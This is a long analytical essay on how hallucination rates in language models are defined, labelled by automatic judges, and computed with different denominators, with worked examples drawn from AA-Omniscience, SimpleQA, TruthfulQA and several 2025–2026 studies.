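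Some researchers think the definition of hallucination should depend on what the text is for. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) points out that a program that turns a database entry into a sentence should express everything in the entry and nothing else. A summary should also add nothing, but it should leave things out. An open-ended question gives the answer no input to express, so the answer can't be checked against a source in the same way. He also finds that published schemes disagree even on simple cases. If a database entry describes a cheap Italian restaurant and the output calls it an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant, this counts as a hallucination under one scheme, an extrinsic hallucination under another and a word error under a third.

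Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, doubts that truth is the right test. He would count any statement that leads readers to believe something false, even if it is literally true. In his example, a basketball report says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15, but Thomas scored his 15 for the other team. No definition in the table would reliably cover this error, since the statement is true and the match data support it. Reiter's proposal fits what people want from a trustworthy report, but it makes the label depend on what readers infer, and readers differ. Some called a statement about a team's "frontcourt" a hallucination and others did not, because they disagreed about how many players the word covers.

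The case for task-specific definitions seems stronger on the question of what should count. An extra date does no harm in an answer about a novel, but a symptom that the patient never mentioned should not appear in the record of a consultation, even if the patient turns out to have had it. However, task-specific definitions let a developer choose whichever one gives the lowest rate, and readers may not notice. Evaluators would remove most of the temptation by reporting flat errors, hedged errors, unsupported but true additions and abstentions separately, as Kim and colleagues recommend for their own three categories. A hospital and a trivia website could then each work out the rate that matters to them.

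The evaluator would still have to say what the answers were checked against. Liu and colleagues concede that no complete reference exists for open-ended questions, so in practice it will be a limited source from a particular date, such as a copy of Wikipedia. The answer that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics is correct if checked against a copy from September 2023, but a hallucination if checked against one from December 2024.

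## Whether automatic labels measure what they are meant to

A test may involve thousands of responses from dozens of models, too many for people to read carefully, so most evaluators have a program apply their definition of hallucination to each one. The first premise in the argument from a low hallucination rate to trustworthiness is that the program's labels pick out hallucinations. Whether they do depends on which features of a response lead the program to label it a hallucination.

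### How a program labels an answer

For question answering, the program usually compares the model's answer with a short reference answer. The simplest comparison is word overlap. ROUGE-L, a score that dates from 2004 and was meant for summaries, uses the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has m words, the reference has r words and the answer has a words, then

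ROUGE-L = 2m / (r + a)

An answer that scores below some threshold counts as a hallucination. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.5 in published work. If the reference is "Jane Austen", the answer "Jane Austen, who finished a first draft in 1797" scores 4/11, or 0.36, so it counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3 and as a hallucination at 0.5. The false answer "Jane Austen did not write Pride and Prejudice" scores higher, at 0.40. No answer of twelve or more words can reach 0.3 against a two-word reference, however accurate it is.

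Entailment models handle paraphrase and negation much better. An entailment model, trained on many sentence pairs that people have labelled, estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The evaluator gives it the reference as the first text and the answer as the second, and usually labels the answer a hallucination if the probability is below 0.5. But if the reference is only "Jane Austen" and the answer adds that the first draft dates from 1797, the date still counts against the answer, even though it is true, because it doesn't follow from the reference.

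The third method uses a language model as a judge. The evaluator gives the model a prompt containing a definition of hallucination, the question, the reference and the answer, and asks for a label. The judge can check the date against information from its training, unless the prompt forbids it. This flexibility makes judges more useful than the older methods, but it also makes their labels depend on how the evaluator words the definition.

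### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a program's labels are any good, researchers compare them with people's labels. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead. If 90% of answers are correct, a program that calls every answer correct will agree with people 90% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the program that calls everything correct, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

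Kappa does not show which kind of error the program makes more often, so one also needs the number of false positives (answers it labels as hallucinations but people accept) and false negatives (hallucinations it misses). If most of the errors are false positives, the measured hallucination rate will be too high, and if most are false negatives, it will be too low.

### Two definitions behind the same label

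Valjakka and colleagues tested all three methods on 900 answers. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking Wikipedia or searching the web when the reference did not settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa = 0.808).

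The study turns the distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness into two formal labels. Let R be the set of reference answers and claims(a) the claims in an answer a. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts it. The two labels, where 1 stands for a hallucination, are

y_faith = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊭ c

y_fact = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊨ ¬c, or is verifiable and not true

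When a right answer includes a true addition, such as the date of Austen's draft, y_faith is 1 and y_fact is 0. This is not rare in question answering, because the reference answers are often a name or a phrase, while chat models tend to reply in paragraphs.

Word overlap and entailment are both close to y_faith, and both agreed poorly with human labels for y_fact. The entailment model's kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on which model wrote the answers, and at least 98% of its errors were false positives. ROUGE-L reached a kappa of 0.35 to 0.47, but only after the researchers tuned its threshold on human labels. The tuned thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, well below the 0.3 or 0.5 used in the published studies.

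### One judge, two prompts

The researchers gave seven judges one prompt that defined faithfulness and another that defined factual correctness. The choice of prompt had the largest effect when GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged Mistral-7B's answers.

The human annotator had marked 153 of the 300 answers as hallucinations, or 51%. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 297, or 99%. It caught every real hallucination, but it also flagged 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator had accepted. The two agreed on 156 answers, so pₒ is 0.52. Expected agreement is

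pₑ = (0.51 × 0.99) + (0.49 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

and kappa comes to about 0.02. As evidence of which answers were factually wrong, the labels were close to worthless.

Under the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 176 of the same answers (59%) as hallucinated. It missed 17 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 40 answers, and kappa rose to 0.62. The same judge therefore gave the same model a hallucination rate of 99% or 59% depending on how the prompt defined hallucination, and a reader of the headline figure would probably never see that definition.

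The error counts in the study also give the rates that other judges would have reported:

| Labeller and prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 51% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 99% | 81% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 59% | 47% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 54% | 48% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 52% | 44% | 36% |
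| Llama-3-8B, factual correctness | 13% | 21% | 22% |

GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the three models in the same order as the annotator under both prompts, which is somewhat reassuring for a buyer who only wants a ranking. However, GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma from seven points to two, and a gap that small could easily disappear in another sample of questions. When Llama-3-8B was the judge, it missed most of the hallucinations and exactly reversed the annotator's ranking.

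The factual-correctness prompt has a different definition from the faithfulness prompt, and it also includes a list of rules and a decision tree. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote a short version of the factual prompt and an elaborate version of the faithfulness prompt, then ran all four with a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini. Across all 900 answers, the improvement came almost entirely from the definition. Changing the short prompt's definition from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71, and adding the decision tree raised it only to 0.74. Adding a decision tree to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.31.

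### Taking out the extra material

If true additions cause the false positives, removing those additions should eliminate them. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. Another model reduced each answer to its core only by deleting words. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened answers, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

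GPT-5-mini then labelled both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. The label changed from wrong to right for 45 answers and from right to wrong for four.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers shortened the answers and saw labels change. Borsboom and colleagues ask for this kind of causal test, although here it reveals an unwanted cause. The test cannot fully separate the effect of added claims from that of length, since the cuts reduced both. Nearly a quarter of the shortened answers still received the wrong label, so something else must also contribute to the errors.

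Even with the better prompt, the judges disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A judge validated on short answers may therefore work less well on a page of medical advice.

The human labels are not perfect either, as the main results rest on one annotator and 258 of the 900 answers broke off mid-text at a length limit. On the 642 complete answers, the three best judges had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 under the factual prompt, compared with 0.83 for the second annotator on the subset of complete answers they labelled. The best judges are therefore close to people on complete, fairly short answers, and most of the overall shortfall comes from the unfinished ones.

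### Whether different measures agree

Besides comparison with human labels, there is convergent evidence, the agreement between different methods that Campbell and Fiske asked for. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such agreement among word-overlap scores, similarity scores, trained classifiers and a GPT-4 judge, using four datasets of dialogue and question answering and 37 language models ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

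The correlations between metrics were mostly weak or absent. Some of this disagreement is expected, because measures of faithfulness and factual correctness should differ. But most metrics also failed to track human labels consistently. One classifier, trained on dialogue, scored 0.83 against human labels on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another, where guessing would score at least 0.50. The GPT-4 judge had the best average score, 0.74.

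Even the agreement that did appear could be misleading. On two of the datasets, a similarity score and a consistency classifier overlapped in more than 80% of their correct labels because both had labeled every response a hallucination, and most of the responses were hallucinations.

Metrics also scored refusals differently. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on a measure of similarity to the reference but raised them on the GPT-4 judge. A developer could honestly report that such a model hallucinated either more or less than its rivals, depending on the metric.

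### Detectors that respond to something else

Answer length also comes up in research on hallucination detectors. Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score depends on which answers the researchers labelled as hallucinations.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, rescored six detectors after replacing ROUGE-L labels with labels from a judge, GPT-4o-mini. In the worst case, a detector based on how improbable the model found its own words fell from 0.852 to 0.584. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides by the lower score. Measured from the starting point, the drop is 31%.)

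The judge's labels matched human labels more closely than ROUGE-L's did. On 200 answers labelled by three people, the judge's agreement score was 0.723 and ROUGE-L's was 0.142. About 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations were fine. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample, but the judge would almost certainly still outperform it.

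They then tried using length alone as a detector. On Mistral's answers, the average length of several attempts at a question scored 0.713 across three datasets. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between attempts, scored 0.732, and Eigenscore, which uses the model's internal states, scored 0.694. Eigenscore's scores also correlated 0.89 with length. On Llama's answers, the best detectors beat average length by a wider margin.

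By the judge's labels, wrong answers did tend to be longer, so a detector that responds to length will catch some of them. But it would also respond to length when accuracy stayed the same. Janiak and colleagues demonstrated this by repeating the sentences in a model's answers without changing their content. With ROUGE-L labels, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. The errors were no easier to detect, but length affected both the labels and the detector.

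*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) examined three scores calculated automatically from a model's internal activity. The hidden score and matrix entropy measure how spread out the model's internal representations of a text are, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The researchers created responses about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, then introduced one type of fault at a time. The table shows the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, with the three topics combined.

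| Fault in the response | Hidden score | Attention score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Right number, hedged | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Reply to a different question | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Contradictory repetitions | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Cut off early | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

The hidden score, the attention score and matrix entropy were all barely better than guessing at detecting a wrong number. The hidden and attention scores responded mainly to irrelevance, and matrix entropy responded mainly to incoherence. A hedged but correct answer was more likely to look like a hallucination than a flatly wrong one.

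Part of the weakness comes from mixing topics. On multiplication alone, the hidden score's AUROC for wrong numbers reached 0.92, but the score's typical level differs so much between topics that a correct answer on one can score worse than a wrong answer on another. Yeats and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each answer with copies containing slightly different numbers, which raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. This fix is easy to apply to numbers but much harder to apply to a paragraph of legal reasoning. The experiment also used only one small model, reading responses it had not written. Still, a chatbot's hallucination rate estimated from the unadjusted hidden score would mostly reflect how often it went off topic.

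### Answers that give themselves away

Some tests avoid labelling new answers by asking the model to choose between a true and a false answer written in advance. TruthfulQA, one of the most widely used tests of truthfulness, now recommends this format. The labels may be perfectly accurate, since people have already checked them, but a model can still choose correctly for reasons unrelated to truth.

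Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on TruthfulQA's 790 pairs of answers. It used six surface features, such as word count, the number of negative words and the frequency of hedges, and never received the question. It still classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

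Some of this has an innocent explanation, since TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions and the right response to a misconception is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not reward negation so heavily. Their stronger evidence comes from 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer and contained negations and hedges, while the true answer was a bare statement. A truth classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA chose correctly in only 27% of these pairs, far below chance. Training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, which excluded those whose surface features most revealed the answer, raised this to 45%. A random set of the same size gave no improvement. On naturally written pairs, cleaning made no significant difference.

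The problem is much worse in HaluEval, a test made specifically for hallucination. Its false answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its true ones, and the six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. Another test, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval and inherits the flaw.

Leading models do not necessarily get their scores by counting negative words. Across 14 open models, the rankings on the cleaned and full versions of TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.915, so the cues may not greatly distort comparisons between models. But a good score on the original version is weaker evidence of truthfulness than it seems, because a model could earn a fair part of it from the cues alone.

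### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

Most of these failures could be blamed on old or weak methods. Word overlap was never suitable for checking facts, and a good enough judge should label answers about as well as a careful person. Several validation studies from 2026 support this. *CrossHallu* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with people's on English and Arabic answers and found 91.1% agreement, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented software packages and functions, the judge's kappa was 0.91, although the researchers had re-examined every disagreement after seeing the judge's label, which may have raised the figure.

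In other studies, agreement between automatic judges and people varied with the setting or the annotator. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge, which matched people on all 200 examples in one setting but on only 83.3% in another. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that three recent judges agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of claims and with a second on 80–90%. GPT-5.2 flagged twelve claims that the human annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the category "overstated" more strictly. Such disagreements come from different thresholds for the label, not from a factual mistake by the person or the judge.

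Comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.7 is the best test of the reply, since both were among the strongest models available to the researchers and both received the same prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human annotator was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on whose answers it was judging, while Claude's was between 0.69 and 0.74. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker OpenAI model, agreed with the annotator more than GPT-5.4 did, with a kappa of 0.39 to 0.59. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the two strong judges were close, at 0.62 to 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.71 to 0.76 for Claude.

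Claude is not necessarily the better judge. The faithfulness prompt defines any unsupported claim as a hallucination and forbids outside knowledge, so GPT-5.4 may have followed it more literally, while Claude applied something closer to ordinary factual correctness. The researchers had no human labels for faithfulness, so they could not tell which judge did the assigned task better. A more capable judge might follow a badly chosen definition even more exactly, so its labels would be further from what the evaluator wanted to measure.

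The reply is right that, with a suitable prompt, strong judges clearly beat weak ones, and Llama-3-8B's reversed ranking is a good reason not to economise too much on the judge. But GPT-5-mini did about as well as GPT-5.4 under the factual prompt, which suggests that, for short factual questions, extra capability stops helping fairly early.

High agreement with human labels also becomes less reassuring as models improve. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked GPT-5-mini against TruthfulQA's human labels and found 95.3% agreement. The judge missed under 0.5% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. If those error rates held elsewhere, a model that hallucinated on 4% of questions would get a measured rate of about 12%, and one that hallucinated on 2% would get about 10%, so halving the true rate would lower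 the measured rate by only about 15%.

An evaluator who knew the judge's error rates could correct for them, but those rates vary with the model under test. Under the factual-correctness prompt, the judge GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 9% of Gemma's acceptable answers and 27% of Mistral's. A fair comparison of Gemma and Mistral would need human labels for a sample of each model's answers.

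## Denominators, abstention and units of counting

Even when every label is correct, the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. One set of OpenAI results gives a rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on which denominator the evaluator chooses. The second premise of the argument from a low rate to trustworthiness is that the rate summarizes a stable tendency. Whether that premise holds depends partly on the denominator, on whether the evaluator counts claims or whole answers, and on how hard the questions are.

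### Three rates from one set of answers

Let c be the number of right answers, i the number of wrong answers and a the number of abstentions. Then

overall error rate = i / (c + i + a)

error rate when answering = i / (c + i)

error rate when not correct = i / (i + a)

The overall error rate is the share of all test questions that the model answers wrongly. The error rate when answering is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The error rate when not correct is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either answered wrongly or abstained from.

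The SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two models give these rates:

| Rate | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 26/100 = 26% | 75/100 = 75% |
| Error rate when answering | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Error rate when not correct | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

The newer model does better on all three, so a buyer choosing between the two can ignore the denominator. The size of its lead, however, depends on the choice of denominator. The older model's rate is about three times the newer model's if abstentions are included and 1.4 times if they are not.

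The 26% hallucination rate that OpenAI reports is a share of all questions, but the model answered only 48 in every hundred. It got 26 of those 48 wrong, so anyone who received a definite answer should have assumed that it was probably false. A user might misread the rate to mean that about three in four of the model's answers are right.

### How AA-Omniscience counts

AA-Omniscience, the factual-knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, uses the error rate when not correct. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as business, health, law and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the models answered without documents or web search. The prompt told them to answer only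 if they were confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

A judge then put each response into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. An answer of "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. If p is the number of partially correct answers, the two main measures are

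hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a)

Partial answers increase the denominator of the hallucination rate without counting as hallucinations, so a model can lower its rate by being vague. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, for a rate of 20/40, or 50%. If ten of its right answers were instead too vague to count as correct, the rate would fall to 20/50, or 40%, with the same errors. The net score would also fall, from 40 to 30, so anyone who read both numbers would notice the problem.

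Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46. Fable was therefore wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions, and its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high setting, has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If A is its accuracy, then

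A − 0.11(1 − A) = 0.54

so A is about 0.59, and Carbon was wrong on about 5% of the questions.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong answers (overall error rate) | 22% | 5% |
| Error rate when answering | 24% | 7% |
| Error rate when not correct | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

The error rates when answering are approximate because they leave out partial answers. On a thousand questions like these, Fable would give roughly 90 more right answers than Carbon and 170 more wrong ones. Someone who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer Fable, which would be hard to guess from rates of 69% and 11%.

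Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It is not among the top three by net score, where third place is 46, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

### Reading a rate with the wrong denominator

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all the questions. That is consistent with the net score of 13 in the same article. A reader who relied on the article's definition would think the model gave more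 than twice as many wrong answers as it did.

Two published rates for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, are even further apart. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% at the model's maximum effort.

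The denominator alone can't explain this gap. If wrong answers made up 4.2% of all responses and 51% of the responses in the same set that weren't correct, the model would have to be right on about 92% of the questions. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience at the time was 67%. The two evaluations must also have differed in some other way, such as their questions, instructions or permitted tools. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points", which would be a large part of a 4.2% rate.

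### When learning raises the rate

Suppose that a developer retrains a model, which learns the answers to 30 questions on which it used to abstain. Nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate when answering | 17% | 11% |
| Error rate when not correct | 20% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 70 |

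The error rate when not correct more than doubles, although the retrained model gives no new wrong answers. The overall error rate stays the same, and the error rate when answering falls.

Something similar probably happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the rise to the model answering more often when it is uncertain.

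Suppose that Opus 4.8 was right on half of the questions, and that the 7 points refer to the net score. It was then wrong on 18%, and the new figures imply that Opus 5 was right on about 59% and wrong on about 20%. The 14-point rise in the hallucination rate would amount to about two more wrong answers per hundred questions, alongside about nine more right ones. If Opus 5 had made the same 18 errors and correctly answered nine questions on which Opus 4.8 abstained, its rate would still have risen to 18/41, or 44%. Only the other six points would need to be explained by more guessing.

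Different denominators can support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Astra answered 60% of the questions correctly, its overall error rate was about 20%, compared with 40% for Sol, and its error rate on the questions it answered was 25%, compared with 42%. "Half as much" would therefore also be a fair description of the overall error rate, and only slightly generous for the error rate on answered questions.

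The effect of learning also appears in the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% in the index, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the answers to another 5% of the questions, all of which it had previously skipped or answered only in part. Its accuracy would rise to 73%, adding 0.5 points to the index. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 22/27, or 81%, subtracting 0.6 points. Fable's index score would fall slightly, although it answered more questions correctly and made no new errors. In practice, a model that learned more would probably also correct some of its errors, which would raise both components.

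### A model that never answers

A model that abstains on every question has an overall error rate and an error rate when not correct of 0%. Its error rate when answering is undefined, since it gives no answers. Its net score is 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. They acknowledge this limitation but add that it hardly arose in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

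Later results weaken that reassurance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that in September 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original version of the test, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. That rate means the model was wrong on at most 1% of the questions. A model of that size can't know many answers that only an expert would know, so it must have abstained on nearly everything. It would rarely mislead anyone but would be almost useless as a source of facts.

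The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, makes a model that abstains on almost every question look worse than the hallucination rate does, because such a model scores near zero and the leading models now score far higher. But the net score also hides differences between models. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and abstains on the other 60 has a net score of 40, and so does one that gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Treating them as equal assumes that one extra right answer makes up for one extra wrong one, and a hospital would probably want a larger penalty for wrong answers.

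### The case for leaving out the right answers

Despite these problems, the error rate when not correct has a use. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, explains that the rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. The overall error rate can't measure this, because a model can keep it low either by knowing a lot or by abstaining.

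For example, suppose that one model answers 95 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 5, while another answers 50 correctly and 5 wrongly and abstains on 45. Both have an overall error rate of 5%, but their error rates when not correct, which count wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, are 100% and 10%. Now suppose that a user asks harder questions, and each model knows the answers to only a fifth of them. If each model abstains as often as before when it does not know the answer, the first will be wrong on 80% of the questions and the second on 8%. A reader could have predicted this difference from the error rates when not correct, but not from the overall error rates.

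This makes the rate useful to developers who can act on an abstention. At launch, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in the test, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems that can send a question to a search tool when the model can't answer it. OpenAI's GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a rate of 81%, so it would have sent far fewer of the questions it couldn't answer to the search tool.

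However, the rate is a poor guide to how reliable Haiku's answers were. Haiku got about 22% of all the questions wrong and 16% right, so about 58% of its definite answers were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5. A user had about as much reason to doubt an answer from Haiku as one from GPT-5, even though their hallucination rates were 26% and 81%.

The defence also assumes that the questions a model didn't get right are the ones it didn't know, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. A model can lower its rate by abstaining on questions it could have answered correctly, because those abstentions are added to the denominator. If the model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 40 abstentions withheld 20 of its right answers, its rate would fall from 20% (10 of 50) to 14% (10 of 70).

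A more serious difficulty is that each model has its own denominator. The questions a strong model fails may be ones where ignorance is hard to recognise. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can abstain, while a model that knows some has to estimate its confidence. A strong model could therefore judge its own knowledge better than a weak one on every question and still have a higher hallucination rate, because the questions in its denominator are harder to judge.

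Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing two models only on the questions that both failed. Questions about invented animals, like those in the HalluLens tests, reduce it further because no model can know the answers, so every question belongs in every model's denominator.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for one short fact at a time, so an answer and a claim are nearly the same thing. In a longer answer they are not. If each claim has a probability q of being wrong, and errors are independent, then the chance that an answer with k claims contains at least one error is

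1 − (1 − q)^k

With an error rate of 1% per claim, about 39% of 50-claim answers contain at least one error. To bring that down to 1% of answers, a developer would need an error rate of about one claim in 5,000.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that starts from the wrong statute will probably make several mistakes that follow from it. At an error rate of 1% per claim, 100 answers of 50 claims each contain 50 errors. If each faulty answer contains ten errors, five answers are faulty. If each error is in a different answer, 50 are. The rate per claim is the same in both cases, but a user who has to discard any answer with an error in it would discard ten times as many in the second case.

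Rankings can also change with the unit of counting. If one model writes 50 claims per answer at a 1% error rate and another writes ten at a 2% error rate, the first ranks higher when the evaluator counts claims. The second ranks higher when the evaluator counts answers with an error, because 18% of its answers contain one, against 39% for the first. A model can also lower its rate per claim by padding. Adding 50 obviously true statements to an answer with 50 claims and five errors cuts the rate from 10% to 5%, but the reader still has the same five errors to find.

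OpenAI reported a 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant. The effect on whole answers therefore depends on the initial error rate per claim. If answers contained 20 claims both before and after the reduction, and errors were independent, a fall in the rate per claim from 2% to 0.95% would reduce the share of answers with at least one error from 33% to 17%. A fall from 20% to 9.5% would reduce that share only from 99% to 86%.

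Which unit is better depends on how people use the text. Someone who looks up one figure in a long report cares about the error rate per claim, while a lawyer who files a document with a court is responsible for all of it. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, scores each piece of work as a whole, so one material hallucination removes all credit even if the work meets every other criterion. If the rule were not limited to material hallucinations, a wrong middle initial would carry the same penalty as an invented precedent.

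### Choosing hard questions

Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make the final set difficult. The launch article then reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly "when given a difficult question". That qualification is essential because the same models would have been right far more often on ordinary questions.

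Suppose that a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 3% wrong, and abstains on 2%. On hard questions it gets 40% right and 30% wrong, and abstains on 30%. Its rates then depend on the mixture:

| Questions in the test | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering | Error rate when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 3% | 3% | 60% |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 6% | 6% | 54% |
| All hard | 30% | 43% | 50% |

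The overall error rate is ten times as high on the hard test as on the easy one, so it reflects the test at least as much as the model. The error rate when not correct changes much less, and in the other direction. This difference depends on the invented numbers, but part of the advantage is general. If an evaluator removes a question that a model got right, the model's error rate when not correct stays the same, because the question was in neither the numerator nor the denominator, but its overall error rate goes up if it made any errors.

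Removing other questions can change any of the rates. If an evaluator keeps the questions that current models answered wrongly and drops many of those on which they abstained, the error rate when not correct will rise for those models. On the hard questions in the example, dropping half of the abstentions would raise it from 50% to 67%. Models released later would not be penalized in the same way, because their answers were not used to choose the questions. Some of their apparent improvement could therefore come from the selection.

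For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. It reports that most models score lower as a result and warns against comparing scores between versions. Claude Fable 5.1's net score, however, rose from 43 on the original version to 46 on the new one.

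## What true-or-false scoring leaves out

The third premise of the argument from a low hallucination rate to trustworthiness is that evaluators lose little that matters by sorting responses or claims into true and false.

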